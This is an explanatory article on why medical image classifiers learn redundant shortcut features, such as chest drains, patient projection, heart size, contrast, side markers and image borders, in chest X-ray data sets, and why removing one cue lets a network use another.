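# Redundant shortcuts in medical imaging models: why removing one confounding feature lets a network switch to another

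## What is a shortcut in a medical image, and when are shortcuts redundant?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but isn't part of what the model should recognise. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, list as examples pen marks next to skin lesions, the position of patients in COVID-19 X-rays, and the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that has learned such a feature scores well only where the feature still accompanies the disease. Removing the feature and retraining does not reliably fix this, because an image with one clue to its origin usually has several, and a network deprived of one can use another.

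### Classifiers, tests and the chest radiograph

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for a label such as "pneumonia". Developers give it thousands of labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels. The network can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the error, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with lungs or disease. The labels are often second-hand. For two of the largest public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (from Stanford's hospital) and NIH-CXR14 (from the US National Institutes of Health), software extracted them from radiologists' written reports.

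*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes the usual split of images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for measuring final performance. An internal test uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses images from other hospitals. A shortcut found only in the training hospitals helps the model as much in an internal test as it did in training, which is why Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, object to the common practice of testing on a random subset of the same pool of images as the training set.

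Three measures of performance matter most. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of diseased images that the model flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged images that are diseased. Both depend on the threshold for flagging. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything well below 0.5 means that the model ranks images the wrong way round. All three measures are averages over the mixture of images in the test set. Kooi gives the example of a model with a recall of 100% on one manufacturer's scanners and 50% on another's. If the first manufacturer supplies 90% of the images, the overall recall is 95%. At a hospital with the opposite mixture, it would be 55%.

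A frontal chest radiograph is taken in one of two projections. The beam enters from the back in the PA projection, usually with the patient standing, and from the front in the AP projection, often at the bedside of a patient too ill to get up. Both show two dark lung fields with the cardiac silhouette (the outline of the heart and the vessels next to it) between them, the diaphragm below, the collarbones near the top, and the shoulder blades, whose shadows may fall over or beside the lungs. Each of these features is a cue, a measurable property that a model could use whether or not it is related to disease.

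### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, a plastic tube through the chest wall. An X-ray taken after treatment shows the tube and often still carries the label "pneumothorax", so a model can predict the label from the tube.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) report this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a model trained on NIH-CXR14 noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without, and its precision fell from 0.90 with a drain to 0.60 without. The model did worse on the cases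 where detection matters more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues checked whether the finding held with other data. They trained networks on CheXpert, half pneumothorax and half other scans, and tested them on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. The images without pneumothorax never showed a drain. Only the make-up of the positive half changed, and the AUC changed with it, as their results for 24,000 development images show:

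| Positive test images | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| Half with drains, half without | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Excluding the drains therefore lowered the score by 4 points on CheXpert and 8 or 9 on NIH-CXR14. On CheXpert, more data of the same kind only narrowed the gap between drained and undrained cases from about 10 points with 4,000 images to 8 with 24,000.

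The drained lungs in NIH-CXR14 seem unlikely to be simply the worse cases, with a larger and more visible collapse. Oakden-Rayner inspected the images and found that the drained cases often showed no other feature of pneumothorax (quoted in Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020, *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*).

Kina and Petersen (2026) ran a more direct test in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They built a CheXpert training set in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. On test images that followed this pattern, an ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.995. On images with a pneumothorax or a drain but not both, the AUC was 0.23, which means the network ranked a drain-only image as more likely to show pneumothorax than a pneumothorax-only image about three times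 out of four. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary data, because Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which an automatic drain detector was most confident.

Performance gaps between subgroups need more careful interpretation. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) reported that MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and reports, had a pneumothorax AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap may not show that the model depends on drains, because they also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain status. If each AUC compares positives and negatives within one group, the drain can't help separate them. The drain labels were also unreliable, as three of five images checked by eye were labelled drain-free but contained a drain.

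A shortcut can also show up as a performance gap between patient groups. Networks often detect pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of that difference to chest drains, which are not equally common in the data for men and women. When drains were balanced, the difference was no longer significant.

### Confounders, and collections with nothing else in them

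A shortcut usually arises from a confounder, a factor associated with both the image's appearance and its label. The drain is visible in the image, and its confounder is treatment. In Kooi's example, the confounder is the recording site. One hospital uses one make of scanner and happens to see more of one type of lung nodule, so the look of that scanner's images predicts the nodule type. Projection can also be a confounder. In two collections of COVID-19 X-rays, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that the share of images with COVID-19 findings differed significantly between projections and was higher in AP images, as would be expected if the sicker patients stayed in bed.

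In all these cases the association is partial. Some pneumothoraces have no drain, and some COVID-19 patients stood up for a PA image. Training on these exceptions pushes the model at least somewhat toward detecting the disease itself. The public COVID-19 collections of 2020 often contained hardly any exceptions because of how people assembled them. Curators gathered the most widely reused collection of COVID-19 cases from publications and websites. It held about 650 images when Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues traced the collections' origins. About 450 showed COVID-19 and only 20 had no finding, so anyone who wanted to train a classifier needed images of healthy lungs from another source.

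The COVID-19 radiography database, a popular compilation on the data-sharing site Kaggle, took its normal and viral-pneumonia images from a children's hospital in Guangzhou. Those patients were between one and five years old. In the main source of COVID-19 cases, the youngest patient was 20 and the mean age was 54. A network trained on this compilation could reach an excellent score by telling young children from adults. Another compilation, COVIDx, combined several COVID-19 collections with pneumonia and normal cases from a relabelled part of the NIH archive. Because its sources overlapped, it risked containing the same patient twice.

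Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call a data set "completely confounded" when the COVID-19 cases and the controls come from separate collections. In such a data set, "has COVID-19" and "comes from the first collection" are the same variable, so a network cannot learn from the training labels which of the two its developers meant. Every systematic difference between the collections predicts the label, whether it lies in the patients' ages, the projection, the contrast, the cropping or the lettering in the corner. Networks can readily detect such differences. The same review cites one study in which a network identified the hospital system and department with more than 99% accuracy, and another in which a network identified the source collection more than 90% of the time from the border of the image alone.

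In Kooi's example, two manufacturers' images look different, and one manufacturer supplies all the diseased cases in the training set. The network can classify the training set perfectly by recognising the manufacturer. If it does, its accuracy is 50% on a test set where both manufacturers supply diseased and healthy cases equally. An internal test would not reveal this problem because it has the same flaw as the training set.

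Mixing images from different sources was widespread in COVID-19 X-ray data sets. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues, 2021) described the available data sets as mostly mixtures of pre-pandemic and pandemic sources. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) examined 19 data sets and listed careless mixing among the field's faults. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, still warns about "remix" data sets and adds that the problem is not unique to COVID-19.

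### When one cue can replace another

Complete confounding leaves a network with many shortcuts to the same label. To say how far one can replace another takes a little information theory. The mutual information between a cue $A$ and a label $Y$,

$$I(Y;A)=\sum_{y,a}p(y,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(y,a)}{p(y)\,p(a)},$$

measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero when the two are independent. The conditional version, $I(Y;B\mid A)$, measures how much a second cue $B$ adds for someone who already knows $A$. Two cues are redundant when each is informative alone, so that $I(Y;A)$ and $I(Y;B)$ are both large, but $I(Y;B\mid A)$ is close to zero. $B$ then adds little while $A$ is present, and a great deal once $A$ is gone. (The relation need not run both ways. If $A$ is the richer cue, it may add plenty to $B$, and deleting it will hurt.)

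In a completely confounded data set, an image's source determines its label. If half the images come from each source, and lung size and image contrast each reveal the source without error, then either cue provides the 1 bit of information needed to determine the label. Once lung size is known, contrast adds 0 bits. If the lung sizes are equalised, contrast still provides the full bit, so the classifier loses no information about the label.

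Real cues are noisier. Suppose that each indicates the correct source in 90% of images and that, within each source, their errors are independent. One cue alone gives 0.53 bits and an AUC of 0.90. The second adds only 0.21 bits, and together they reach an AUC of 0.97. Removing either one lowers the AUC to 0.90, which many developers would still consider good enough to publish, even though the model has learned nothing about disease. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that only perfectly correlated variables are truly redundant, because averaging noisy copies reduces the noise. Most shortcuts in radiographs are presumably noisy, so a network can lower its training loss by using several at once, and it can still rely on the others when one is removed.

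Unlike redundant cues, complementary cues predict the label only in combination. For example, technicians might place a lead marker on the left for positive cases and on the right for negative ones on one scanner, and do the reverse on a second scanner. If each scanner is used for equal numbers of positive and negative cases, neither the marker's side nor the scanner alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it completely. Removing either cue makes the other useless, so complementary shortcuts are much easier to eliminate than redundant ones.

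Two cues can be partly redundant and partly complementary at the same time. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, dealt with this by splitting the information that several variables carry about another into parts that are never negative. For two cues there are four: what only $A$ provides, what only $B$ provides, what both provide redundantly, and what emerges only from the combination, which they call synergy. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, set out how the parts fit the older quantities:

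$$I(Y;B)=\text{unique}_B+\text{shared},\qquad I(Y;B\mid A)=\text{unique}_B+\text{synergy}.$$

If $I(Y;B\mid A)$ is near zero, then so are both of its terms, and $A$ provides all the information about the label that $B$ does. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives shared information minus synergy. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) uses such a difference as a "degree of redundancy", which is positive for redundant cues and negative for complementary ones. A value of zero is ambiguous because shared information and synergy may cancel.

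All of this describes a data set. It shows that $B$ could substitute for $A$, but not whether a particular network has learned $B$ or would learn it if $A$ were missing.

### Three ways to remove a feature

Researchers who report that they "removed" a feature may have done any of three things, and the results are not interchangeable.

They may have altered the test images of a trained model, for instance by painting out the drain, and checked whether the score changed. The weights stay fixed, so the network cannot learn anything new, and the experiment can only expose a cue that the network already uses. It may miss even that cue when shortcuts are redundant, because the score of a network that has learned both $A$ and $B$ may barely change when $A$ is removed. A large drop may not mean that the network relied on the cue either, since the edited images may be unlike anything it was trained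 on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their network classified 76.7% of the intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value.

Yet most of the information was still there. When Hooker and colleagues made the same replacement in the training images and trained new networks from scratch, accuracy recovered to 63.5%. Retraining on altered images therefore tests whether what remains in them is enough to predict the label, and the new network can learn cues that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues warn that, where features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They recommend removing features in increasing amounts to find the point at which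 performance breaks down. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the model's quality, and that retraining may introduce its own confounds. For a medical classifier, an unchanged AUC after retraining is not evidence that the network now relies on signs of the disease.

The remaining option is to leave the images unchanged and erase the shortcut information inside the network. A classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and then computes the score from it. Kina and Petersen describe methods that add a penalty during training whenever the shortcut can be predicted from the representation. The network adjusts its weights under that penalty, so here too it can learn either the disease or a shortcut that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a penalty on drains doesn't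 stop the network from using projection. Under complete confounding, this can't be solved by erasing the data source itself to cover every such cue at once, because the source and the label are identical and erasing one erases the other. A penalty that compares sources only within each class doesn't help either, because each class comes from a single source and no comparison is possible.

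## Which features of a chest radiograph reveal where it was taken?

Positioning the patient, recording and processing the exposure, and exporting the file to a data set all leave traces of where a chest radiograph was taken. Positioning differs most between patients who can stand for a PA view and those who need an AP view in bed.

The standing view follows a fairly strict protocol. Radiopaedia's *Chest (PA view)* gives 180 cm as the distance from the X-ray source to the detector, and the University of Missouri System's *Thorax and Abdomen* gives 72 inches, or 183 cm. The patient takes a deep breath and rolls the shoulders forward to move the shoulder blades off the lungs. A patient propped up in a hospital bed often can't do either, and there is rarely room to put a mobile machine about 180 cm away.

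### Lung fields and shoulder blades

The size of the lung fields in an image depends on the patient's build and age, the depth of the breath, the magnification, and how tightly the image is cropped. Radiographers judge the depth of the breath by counting ribs. According to Radiopaedia, a good PA view shows at most ten posterior ribs above the diaphragm. A patient who is slumped or breathless usually inhales less, so the diaphragm sits higher and the lung fields look shorter.

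Researchers can measure lung size with a program that segments the lungs (marks which pixels belong to them) and records their height, width and share of the image area. The area share depends on both anatomy and cropping, while cropping has less effect on the rib count and the ratio of height to width. The evidence that classifiers use lung size is indirect. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained COVID-19 classifiers on mixed collections and drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's score. The maps often highlighted the diaphragm, which could mean that the networks used lung height or that they used the diaphragm's position in the frame for some other reason.

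Radiologists themselves use the shoulder blades to tell AP from PA images. For an unlabelled image, Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Quality* recommends looking at the inner edges of the blades. A researcher could measure the share of the lung area that the blades cover, or the distance from each inner edge to the outer border of the lung as a fraction of chest width.

Classifiers could plausibly use the position of the shoulder blades too, but the evidence comes from the nearby collarbones. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbone region to the top of an image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, so the position of the shoulders affects their networks' predictions. They didn't move the shoulder blades separately. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues, *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) and *Training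 certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compare data sets mainly on grey levels, contrast and sharpness, and don't establish how much the position of the shoulder blades differs between the public collections.

### The size of the heart

X-rays spread out from their source in straight lines, so a body part casts a larger shadow the further it is from the detector, as Radiology Masterclass' *Basics of X-ray Physics* explains. Let $D$ be the distance from source to detector and $d$ the distance from heart to detector. The heart is then $D-d$ from the source, and by similar triangles its shadow is wider than the heart itself by a factor of

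$$M=\frac{D}{D-d}.$$

The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so $d$ is small in a PA view, where the chest faces the detector. In an AP view, $d$ is larger and the source is usually closer. The table shows the effect on a heart 13 cm wide. The 180 cm distance is standard for PA views; the other distances are illustrative.

| View | $D$ | $d$ | Magnification | Width of the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
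| PA, standing | 180 cm | 5 cm | 1.03 | 13.4 cm |
| AP, source kept at 180 cm | 180 cm | 15 cm | 1.09 | 14.2 cm |
| AP, bedside | 100 cm | 15 cm | 1.18 | 15.3 cm |

Turning the patient around adds about 0.8 cm to the heart's apparent size, and moving the X-ray source closer adds another 1.1 cm. Two hospitals that take AP views from different distances will therefore produce images in which the heart appears larger at one than at the other.

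Radiologists usually express heart size as the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest. The ratio cancels part of the magnification because the chest's shadow is enlarged too. Suppose the chest is 28 cm across at its widest and this part lies 11 cm from the detector in both views. The ratio is then 0.45 in the PA view and 0.49 in the bedside view, a rise of about 8%, while the heart's shadow grows by 14%.

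Doctors allow for a bigger difference than that. King's College London's *How to Interpret a CXR* gives the upper limit for the ratio as 50% on a PA film and 60% on an AP film. These are limits, not averages, so they may simply be generous, but more than the geometry changes when a patient is in bed. Pressure from the abdomen makes the heart lie more horizontally, which raises the ratio, as e-SAFE's *Cardiothoracic Ratio* notes for obesity and pregnancy. A high diaphragm after a shallow breath presumably has a similar effect. Radiology Masterclass' *Anterior-posterior (AP) image* shows a patient whose heart looks too large in an AP view and normal in a PA view, though the AP view was also tilted.

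The heart's apparent width also varies because a network receives pixels, not centimetres. Many developers shrink each image to a square of 224 by 224 pixels. If the detector measures 35 by 43 cm and the file shows all of it, the 13.4 cm heart shadow spans 86 pixels when the detector is upright and 70 when it is on its side. The 15.3 cm bedside shadow spans 98 pixels on the upright detector. So a hospital's habit of turning the detector can change the apparent width of the heart by more than the projection does.

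Software can measure the ratio automatically. *Segmentation-based cardiomegaly detection based on semi-supervised estimation of cardiothoracic ratio* (Thiam, Kloth and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that outlines the heart with one network and the lungs with another, draws a box around each, and divides the width of the heart box by the width of the lung box. *Evaluation of the feasibility of explainable computer-aided detection of cardiomegaly* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports an average error of about 0.02 for two systems tested on 1,000 PA images. Where lesions hid the border of the heart, the error rose to nearly 0.06, and the average measured ratio was 0.514 instead of 0.543. An error of nearly 0.06 is larger than the shift from 0.45 to 0.49 in the example above, so a comparison of severe pneumonia cases with healthy controls could easily underestimate heart size in the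 pneumonia images.

DeGrave and colleagues found that their saliency maps highlighted the heart's outline and the diaphragm. They attribute this to differences in positioning and projection, because radiologists don't routinely examine either region for COVID-19. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by changing the size of the heart and checking the model's score.

### Grey levels and contrast

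A detector records many more shades than a screen can show, and the manufacturer's software controls how they appear. Zhang and colleagues attribute differences in contrast and sharpness between hospitals to the type and generation of the machine, its components, the manufacturer's processing and the protocol that the technologist follows. Bedside images are also often taken without the grid that blocks scattered X-rays, which reduce contrast.

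Exporting the images adds further differences. Dhont and colleagues worked with two widely used sources of COVID-19 images, BIMCV from the Valencian region of Spain and a version of the compilation COVIDx. Both contained PNG and JPEG files of various sizes, some with 8 bits per pixel (256 shades) and some with 16 (65,536 shades). Whoever converts a 16-bit image to 8 bits must choose which shades to merge, and that choice may differ between archives.

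The simplest measurement is the histogram, which counts how many pixels have each shade. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues compared histograms using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical histograms to 1 (using base-2 logarithms) for histograms that don't overlap. They took 1,000 pneumonia images and 1,000 controls from each of three collections. The histograms of the area outside the lungs formed visible clusters of mostly cases or mostly controls in PadChest, which comes from one Spanish hospital, and in a set that the Radiological Society of North America labelled, but not in CheXpert. Grey levels can therefore correlate with the label even within a single collection. The researchers suggest that hospitals may use different machines for patients they strongly suspect of having the disease.

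Histogram equalisation is a common attempt to remove such differences. It spreads the shades so that each part of the scale contains roughly the same number of pixels. Dhont and colleagues equalised all their images, and their networks still learned to recognise the source, even with everything outside the lungs blacked out. They concluded that the networks were using differences in overall intensity, such as contrast and noise, because they had ruled out text and symbols. But the outline of the lungs was still visible and could also have revealed the source. Overall brightness is also an unlikely explanation, because equalisation gives every image nearly the same histogram. Noise, local contrast and the arrangement of the shades are more likely explanations.

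Equalisation can carry a trace of one cue into another part of the image. It replaces each pixel's shade with its rank among all the pixels. If a white margin fills 20% of a picture clipped from a journal, equalisation confines the rest of the image, including the lungs, to the lower 80% of the scale. Deleting the margin afterwards leaves the lungs darker than in an image that never had one.

### Sharpness, texture and the size of the crop

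Movement, detector resolution, edge-enhancing software, compression and resizing all affect how much fine detail an image contains. This detail can be measured by using a Fourier transform to split the image into coarse and fine patterns, then calculating the share of fine ones. Beam geometry has little effect at the resolution most classifiers use. An X-ray source 1 mm across blurs the heart's edge by $M-1$ millimetres, which is 0.18 mm in the bedside example and 0.03 mm in the standing one. In an image 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm, so neither blur would show. A difference in sharpness at that size more likely comes from movement, processing or the file's history. DeGrave and colleagues used published figures and web images as COVID-19 cases, and many of these had presumably been resized and compressed.

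Zhang and colleagues found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx. Networks trained only to recognise altered sharpness or contrast separated the two classes with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 in three data sets assembled by medical professionals. Any classifier trained on COVIDx could therefore have used these differences.

Resizing alone can affect a network's performance. In 2023, University of Chicago researchers published test results for a COVID-19 classifier whose software shrank each radiograph, found the lungs, cut out the smallest rectangle around them and enlarged it for the classifier. The researchers then cut the same rectangles from the full-size radiographs without retraining the network. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.74 on standard images and from 0.73 to 0.72 on soft-tissue images, in which the bones are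 largely invisible. For a version that combined both types, it fell from 0.78 to 0.69. When the researchers shrank the large crops to the earlier size, the three AUCs were 0.76, 0.72 and 0.75, respectively.

The first two changes are small enough to ignore, but the third is not. What varied was the number of pixels in the crop, while the patients and their lungs stayed the same, so the result concerns resampling and is not evidence that the network used lung size. The two can be connected, though. When software enlarges every crop to the same final size, a small pair of lungs needs more enlargement than a large pair and ends up blurrier. A developer who crops to the lungs in order to equalise their size may thus turn a difference in size into a difference in sharpness. (The same network scored only 0.58 on uncropped images in a later test set, against 0.67 on cropped ones, but it had trained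 on crops and had no reason to handle whole radiographs well.)

### Markers, text and borders

Radiographers place a lead letter on the detector to mark the patient's left or right side, and each hospital has its own letters and places them in its own way. Software may also label the image with the view, the patient's posture or the hospital's name. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) describes these "hospital tokens" as typical examples of shortcut learning. Images from publications can also contain arrows pointing to the disease. Text-detection software can count and locate most of these marks, and a researcher can compare their shape and position between sources.

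The evidence that networks use markers is stronger than the evidence that they use any anatomical cue. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between images, the scores moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

The borders of a radiograph come from the shutters that narrow the beam, rotation of the image, padding that makes it square, and careless clipping. The brightness of the outermost strip of pixels and the width of any uniform margin are easy to measure. DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to make COVID-negative radiographs look positive and the reverse. These networks altered the brightness of the borders, so the borders differed between the positive and negative collections. The classifiers' saliency maps also highlighted the edges, which suggests that the classifiers used this difference.

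### One cause behind several cues

Radiology Masterclass' example of an AP view comes from a mobile machine in a resuscitation room. The shoulder blades lie over both lungs, the heart looks too large, and the image is marked "AP SITTING". All of this follows from X-raying the patient sitting up with a mobile machine. If the patient also couldn't inhale fully, the lung fields would be smaller. A network could identify the view from any of these features, and if the view predicts the label, each feature does too.

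A hypothetical example shows how redundant the cues to a radiograph's view can be. Suppose that 80% of the COVID-19 images in a data set are AP views, against 20% of the others. Classifying by view alone then gives an AUC of 0.80. Suppose also that heart size, shoulder-blade position and lung height each identify the view correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. One of these cues alone gives an AUC of 0.77, two give 0.796, and all three give 0.799, so removing one of the three lowers the AUC by only 0.003. Adding more such cues can't raise the AUC above 0.80, because they only help identify the view. Real errors are probably not independent, since a slim patient who sits up straight may look like a PA case in several ways at once. This would make the cues even more redundant.

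Using only PA views removes many of these differences, but contrast, sharpness, borders and file format also depend on the machine and the archive. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues used only PA images from PadChest and still found different background histograms for cases and controls. DeGrave and colleagues also built a data set by combining PadChest with a COVID-19 collection from the same Spanish region and research team. Networks trained on it again did well on unseen images from those sources and badly on images from elsewhere.

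The two groups of causes also overlap. At the University of Chicago, most of the portable images came from Canon machines and most of the stationary ones from GE and Fujifilm. At such a hospital, the look of a manufacturer's processing reveals the projection, even if every visible difference in anatomy is gone.

### What remains inside the lungs

Masking sets every pixel outside the lungs to a constant value, and developers often use it to force a network to look at the lungs. It removes some of these cues completely and hardly touches others:

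| Cue | After lung masking | Evidence that classifiers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lung size and outline | Remain, and the mask makes the outline clearer | Indirect, from saliency maps |
| Shoulder blades | Remain where they overlap the lungs | Plausible; the edit moved the collarbones |
| Heart size | Remains partly, as the inner edge of the lungs | Indirect, from saliency maps |
| Intensity and contrast | Remain | Inferred by elimination |
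| Sharpness and texture | Remain | Plausible; the cue is present in COVIDx |
| Markers and text | Disappear unless they lie over the lungs | Direct, from swapping markers |
| Image borders | Disappear, apart from traces of earlier processing | Indirect, from saliency maps and generated images |

Masking everything outside the lungs thus mostly removes the cue with the most direct evidence. Much of the heart's outline remains because the lungs surround it. Even a silhouette of white lungs on a black background would preserve this outline and the height of the diaphragm.

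The shape of a lung mask can itself reveal the label, because pneumonia blurs the edge of the lung and segmentation software may therefore make more mistakes on cases than on controls. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues checked for this in PadChest by covering the lungs with rectangles instead of exact masks, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring for their experiment, but it may not apply to masks that leave the lungs visible.

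### When a cue is also a sign of disease

Some of these measurements can reflect either disease or the way the image was taken, so they aren't always shortcuts. Small lung fields may mean that the patient was in bed or that stiff, inflamed lungs did not fill fully. A heart may look wide because of the projection or because of heart failure. Under King's College London's limits, a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55 is too high in a PA view but acceptable in an AP view. A network therefore needs to recognise the projection to interpret heart size correctly, so this ability is not a fault in itself.

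Contrast is even harder to separate from signs of disease. COVID-19 pneumonia makes parts of the lungs hazy, and DeGrave and colleagues' image-generating networks added haze to both lungs when turning a negative image into a positive one. The haze is a real sign of the disease, but it also changes the image's contrast, as a different machine would. Zhang and colleagues therefore call contrast and sharpness "intrinsic" shortcuts, and any correction for them has to leave the disease visible.

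The projection does give some information about a patient's health, since patients who can't stand tend to be sicker. But the doctor who ordered the bedside X-ray already knows that, so a classifier that repeats it adds nothing. A classifier that relies on projection will also fail in a hospital that X-rays everyone in bed.

Comparing images taken under the same circumstances can help separate the effects of illness from those of the view and the machine. If COVID-19 patients have smaller lung fields than other patients in PA views from the same machine in the same hospital, the view and the machine can't explain the difference, and illness becomes a more likely cause. This comparison is impossible in a completely confounded data set.

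## How do we know that one network can use several such features at once?

Most of the evidence comes from an audit by DeGrave and colleagues (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021). Their COVID-19 classifiers responded to both the side markers and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a revised account with additional checks.

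### Two data sets and a drop in the score

Researchers who published COVID-19 classifiers in 2020 usually released instructions for building them but not the trained networks, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave's team therefore trained its own. The main one was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, already trained on ImageNet's photographs. It had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for the findings labelled in NIH-CXR14. The team trained it five times on different random splits of the images, keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of each split.

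Dataset I was built in the usual way for 2020. It combined 112,120 images from NIH-CXR14, none with COVID-19, and 408 from GitHub-COVID, a collection its curators gathered from publications and websites. Of those 408, 312 showed COVID-19. The other 96 were the only negative images from the same source as the positives, so source and diagnosis were almost completely confounded. A network that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 0.9996 on the whole dataset.

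Dataset II took its 96,270 negative images from PadChest and its 1,596 positive ones from BIMCV. Both collections came from the same region and research team, which made Dataset II look safer, but they covered different periods, and BIMCV, unlike PadChest, drew on several hospitals.

Each data set served as the external test for networks trained on the other:

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
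|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 ± 0.006 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's predictive performance. They measure performance as the distance above chance (0.5), which fell from 0.492 to 0.26 as the score fell from 0.992 to 0.76, a loss of 47%. The second drop is 60% by the same measure. The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science department, reported that accuracy had fallen by half, which is a different and stronger claim.

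### Could something other than shortcuts explain the drop?

A large network might pick up accidental patterns that a smaller one would miss, so DeGrave and colleagues trained two simpler models. These were AlexNet, a much older network, and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of 1,024 general image features from a network that had never been trained on radiographs. Their external AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, no better than the DenseNet's. One of the four internal AUCs was only 0.75, so its gap was smaller because the model also performed poorly on internal data. Six other designs, three of them built for COVID-19, had internal AUCs of 0.95 or more and external AUCs between 0.57 and 0.80.

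This doesn't settle whether network size matters in general, because the earlier work that linked large networks to accidental patterns used a training method that gives extra weight to rare cases. DeGrave and colleagues deliberately used ordinary training.

Another test examined whether the 14 extra outputs had caused the poor external performance. Networks trained with a single COVID-19 output did no better on external data, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62.

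A more serious possibility is that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two data sets. Authors tend to publish X-rays on which the disease is visible, so most positives in GitHub-COVID probably showed it. BIMCV's labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the X-ray looks normal. The team relabelled BIMCV so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the new labels had an internal AUC of 0.973 and an external AUC of 0.74 ± 0.07. The external AUC had been 0.70 ± 0.05 before the relabelling, so most of the gap remained.

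That test covers networks trained on Dataset II. In the other direction, differing definitions could explain more of the drop, because no classifier can detect a disease that has left no mark on the image. If a share $q$ of the positive patients have normal-looking X-rays, a classifier that detects every visible case and does no better than chance on the rest has an AUC of $1-q/2$, which is 0.85 when $q$ is 30%. Nearly half the positive X-rays in BIMCV would have to look normal for this alone to lower the AUC to 0.76. Shortcuts remain the likelier explanation for most of the drop, though perhaps not all of it.

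### What the saliency maps highlighted

A drop in the AUC doesn't identify the features responsible. To look for them, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares an image $x$ with a reference image $x'$, here a training image without COVID-19, by blending gradually from one to the other. At each stage it measures how much a small change in pixel $i$ would alter the network's output $f$. The importance of the pixel is the average

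$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

over many references and over random values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A pixel therefore scores highly if it differs from the references and the output is sensitive to it.

No single feature accounts for all the maps. In one image without COVID-19, the map highlighted both the lungs and the side marker. In one image with COVID-19, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Other maps highlighted the heart's outline, or the arrows that authors had drawn on published figures.

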